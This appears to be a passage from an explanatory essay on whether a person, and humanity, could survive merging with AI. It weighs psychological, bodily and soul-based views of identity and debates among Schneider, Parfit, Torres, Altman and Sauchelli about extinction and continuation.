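| What a person is | Whether she could survive merging |
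|---|---|
| A psychology: memories, beliefs and character that continue over time | Yes, if enough of them continue |
| A brain and body | Not if machine parts replace the brain, but possibly if they only add to it |
| An immaterial soul | Only if the soul stays with the enhanced brain |
| Nothing lasting, because the self is an illusion | The question doesn't arise |

The psychological theory is the most favourable to merging, and can even provide a reason for it. Someone with Alzheimer's disease loses her links to her earlier self as she loses her memories, and a device that preserved them might help her remain the same person. Some philosophers add that a person must also make sense of her life as a story. An AI could complicate this by choosing and arranging her memories for her, making the story a biography instead of an autobiography. Turner and Schneider leave open whether it matters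 who puts the story together.

If a person is her brain and body, she might survive Kurzweil's merger but gain much less than he promises. The layers in the cloud would be equipment attached to her, so she would still be using a very good tool. When they did 99.9 per cent of the thinking, nearly all of what Kurzweil counts as her mind would be part of that equipment.

#### Replies to Schneider

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that identity isn't what matters in survival. If someone tomorrow will have a woman's memories, intentions and character because she has them today, she has what is worth caring about, whether or not that person is strictly her. Parfit's view makes Schneider's objection less frightening, but it makes survival a matter of degree. A woman may have strong psychological links to her merged self next year and very weak ones to a mind a million times larger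 in 2045, so she would have less reason to care what happens to that larger mind.

Turner and Schneider also reject the idea, popular with advocates of merging, that the mind is a program. They argue that a program is abstract, like an equation, whereas a mind exists at a particular time and causes things to happen. But a program does both when it runs, so advocates can say that a mind is a running program. Kurzweil's river is also a pattern that exists in time and has effects.

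Whether the merged being would be conscious is a separate question. If chips can't support consciousness, a person who replaced the wrong tissue might go on talking and acting without experiencing anything. Schneider proposes putting chips into the relevant parts of patients' brains and checking whether the patients report any loss of experience. But a chip that reproduced all the old signals would make a patient say she felt fine even if the chip didn't support consciousness. Turner and Schneider admit that identity is even harder to test, because a copy would remember being the original and sincerely claim to be her.

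Schneider doesn't oppose enhancement. In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Horgan asks her why she calls herself a transhumanist (someone who wants technology to extend human intelligence and lifespan) when she doubts that uploading would make anyone immortal. She replies that the transhumanist vision enthralled her as a student. She and Turner advise people to add to healthy brain tissue without replacing it. They want regulators to make sure customers hear about the dispute over identity before they buy, much as a genetic counsellor explains a test before a patient takes it. Kurzweil's cloud layers would add to the brain without replacing tissue, but Turner and Schneider warn that a person might not survive even additions if they were radical enough.

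How much this doubt should matter depends on what someone has to lose. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that merging would end her, and cares only about how long she lives. If she is 30 and expects another 50 years, merging is worth the risk only if she would live more than 62.5 years should it succeed (50 ÷ 0.8). If she is ill and has one year left, she would need only more than 15 months (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 years). Someone who shares Musk's worst fears is in much the same position as the patient, because she doesn't expect to live long beside a separate superintelligence. She therefore has a reason to risk her identity that a healthy person who shares only Kurzweil's hopes lacks.

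### Whether humanity would survive

Sam Altman's 2017 essay presents a "successful merge", in which humans and AI form one team, as a way to avoid extinction. Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, thinks this merge would itself amount to extinction. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* sets out Torres's argument that a superintelligence can't become a biological human, so humans would have to become digital, and digital beings are not *Homo sapiens*.

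Torres also supports this with Altman's 2016 comments to The New Yorker that the "full-on-crazy version of the merge" was uploading brains to the cloud, and that he would love it. Two years later Altman signed up with the start-up Nectome to have his brain digitised when he dies.

These remarks show what Altman would like for himself, not that every merge he would call successful ends the species. He called uploading the crazy version, which implies milder ones, and his essay mentions electrodes. A woman with electrodes in her brain is still human, and so are her children. Torres's charge may better fit Kurzweil, who expects the brain to supply only a tiny part of the mind by 2045. Later generations might see no reason to keep the brain.

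One answer to Torres is that descendants who keep our values are our continuation, whatever they are made of. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, finds similar ideas among philosophers who study threats to humanity. Toby Ord counts any new kinds of moral agents that people create as part of humanity. Hilary Greaves writes that evolving into a different species wouldn't in itself be concerning. Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage changes our descendants so much that biologists class them as a new species, but they still speak some of our languages, appreciate most of our culture and improve on our technology. Many people would hesitate to say that humanity had died out in that case.

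But under this answer, a separate superintelligence that killed everyone and then carried on our art and science might also count as our continuation, so an outcome Musk considers a failure would become a success. Defenders can reply that an AI that killed us wouldn't have kept our values, but they would still have to say whether one that outlived us without killing us would count as our continuation.

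Sauchelli argues that whether humanity would survive merging with AI depends on what we are. If people are living organisms, no digital being can be one of us, and replacing most of our bodies would be extinction, even if we did it to survive on a ruined planet. If people are minds that could run on any suitable material, a superintelligence with the right kind of mind could be one of us. Sauchelli is not convinced that digital systems can have the kind of consciousness people have, and so doubts that today's AI qualifies.

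Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", partly because it may matter to people that human bodies continue to exist. Sauchelli objects that this preference would need a strong reason behind it to justify policies. But people care about their own grandchildren without proving that they are better than other children, and caring about one's own species may need no more justification.

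Even if descendants who keep our values would continue humanity, they wouldn't save the people alive today. Such descendants could fulfil Kurzweil's hope that intelligence will spread through the universe, but not his promise of longer lives. They also wouldn't count as a success for Musk if everyone he wanted to protect had died. And if merging changes what people want, their descendants may not keep our values.

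Torres also argues that most people would refuse to become digital, and that the billionaires in control would exclude most of the rest. According to Torres, Altman expects the people left behind to be enslaved. Altman told The New Yorker that without a merge "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us", but he was talking about humanity as a whole, not individuals who opt out. Torres is still right to ask what would happen to those individuals. *Homo sapiens* could disappear without violence if each generation freely chose to merge and the last unmerged people died of old age. A language can die in a similar way, when parents raise their children in another one, and people may mourn it without blaming anyone. But if a few companies made life impossible for everyone who refused an implant, those companies would be to blame.
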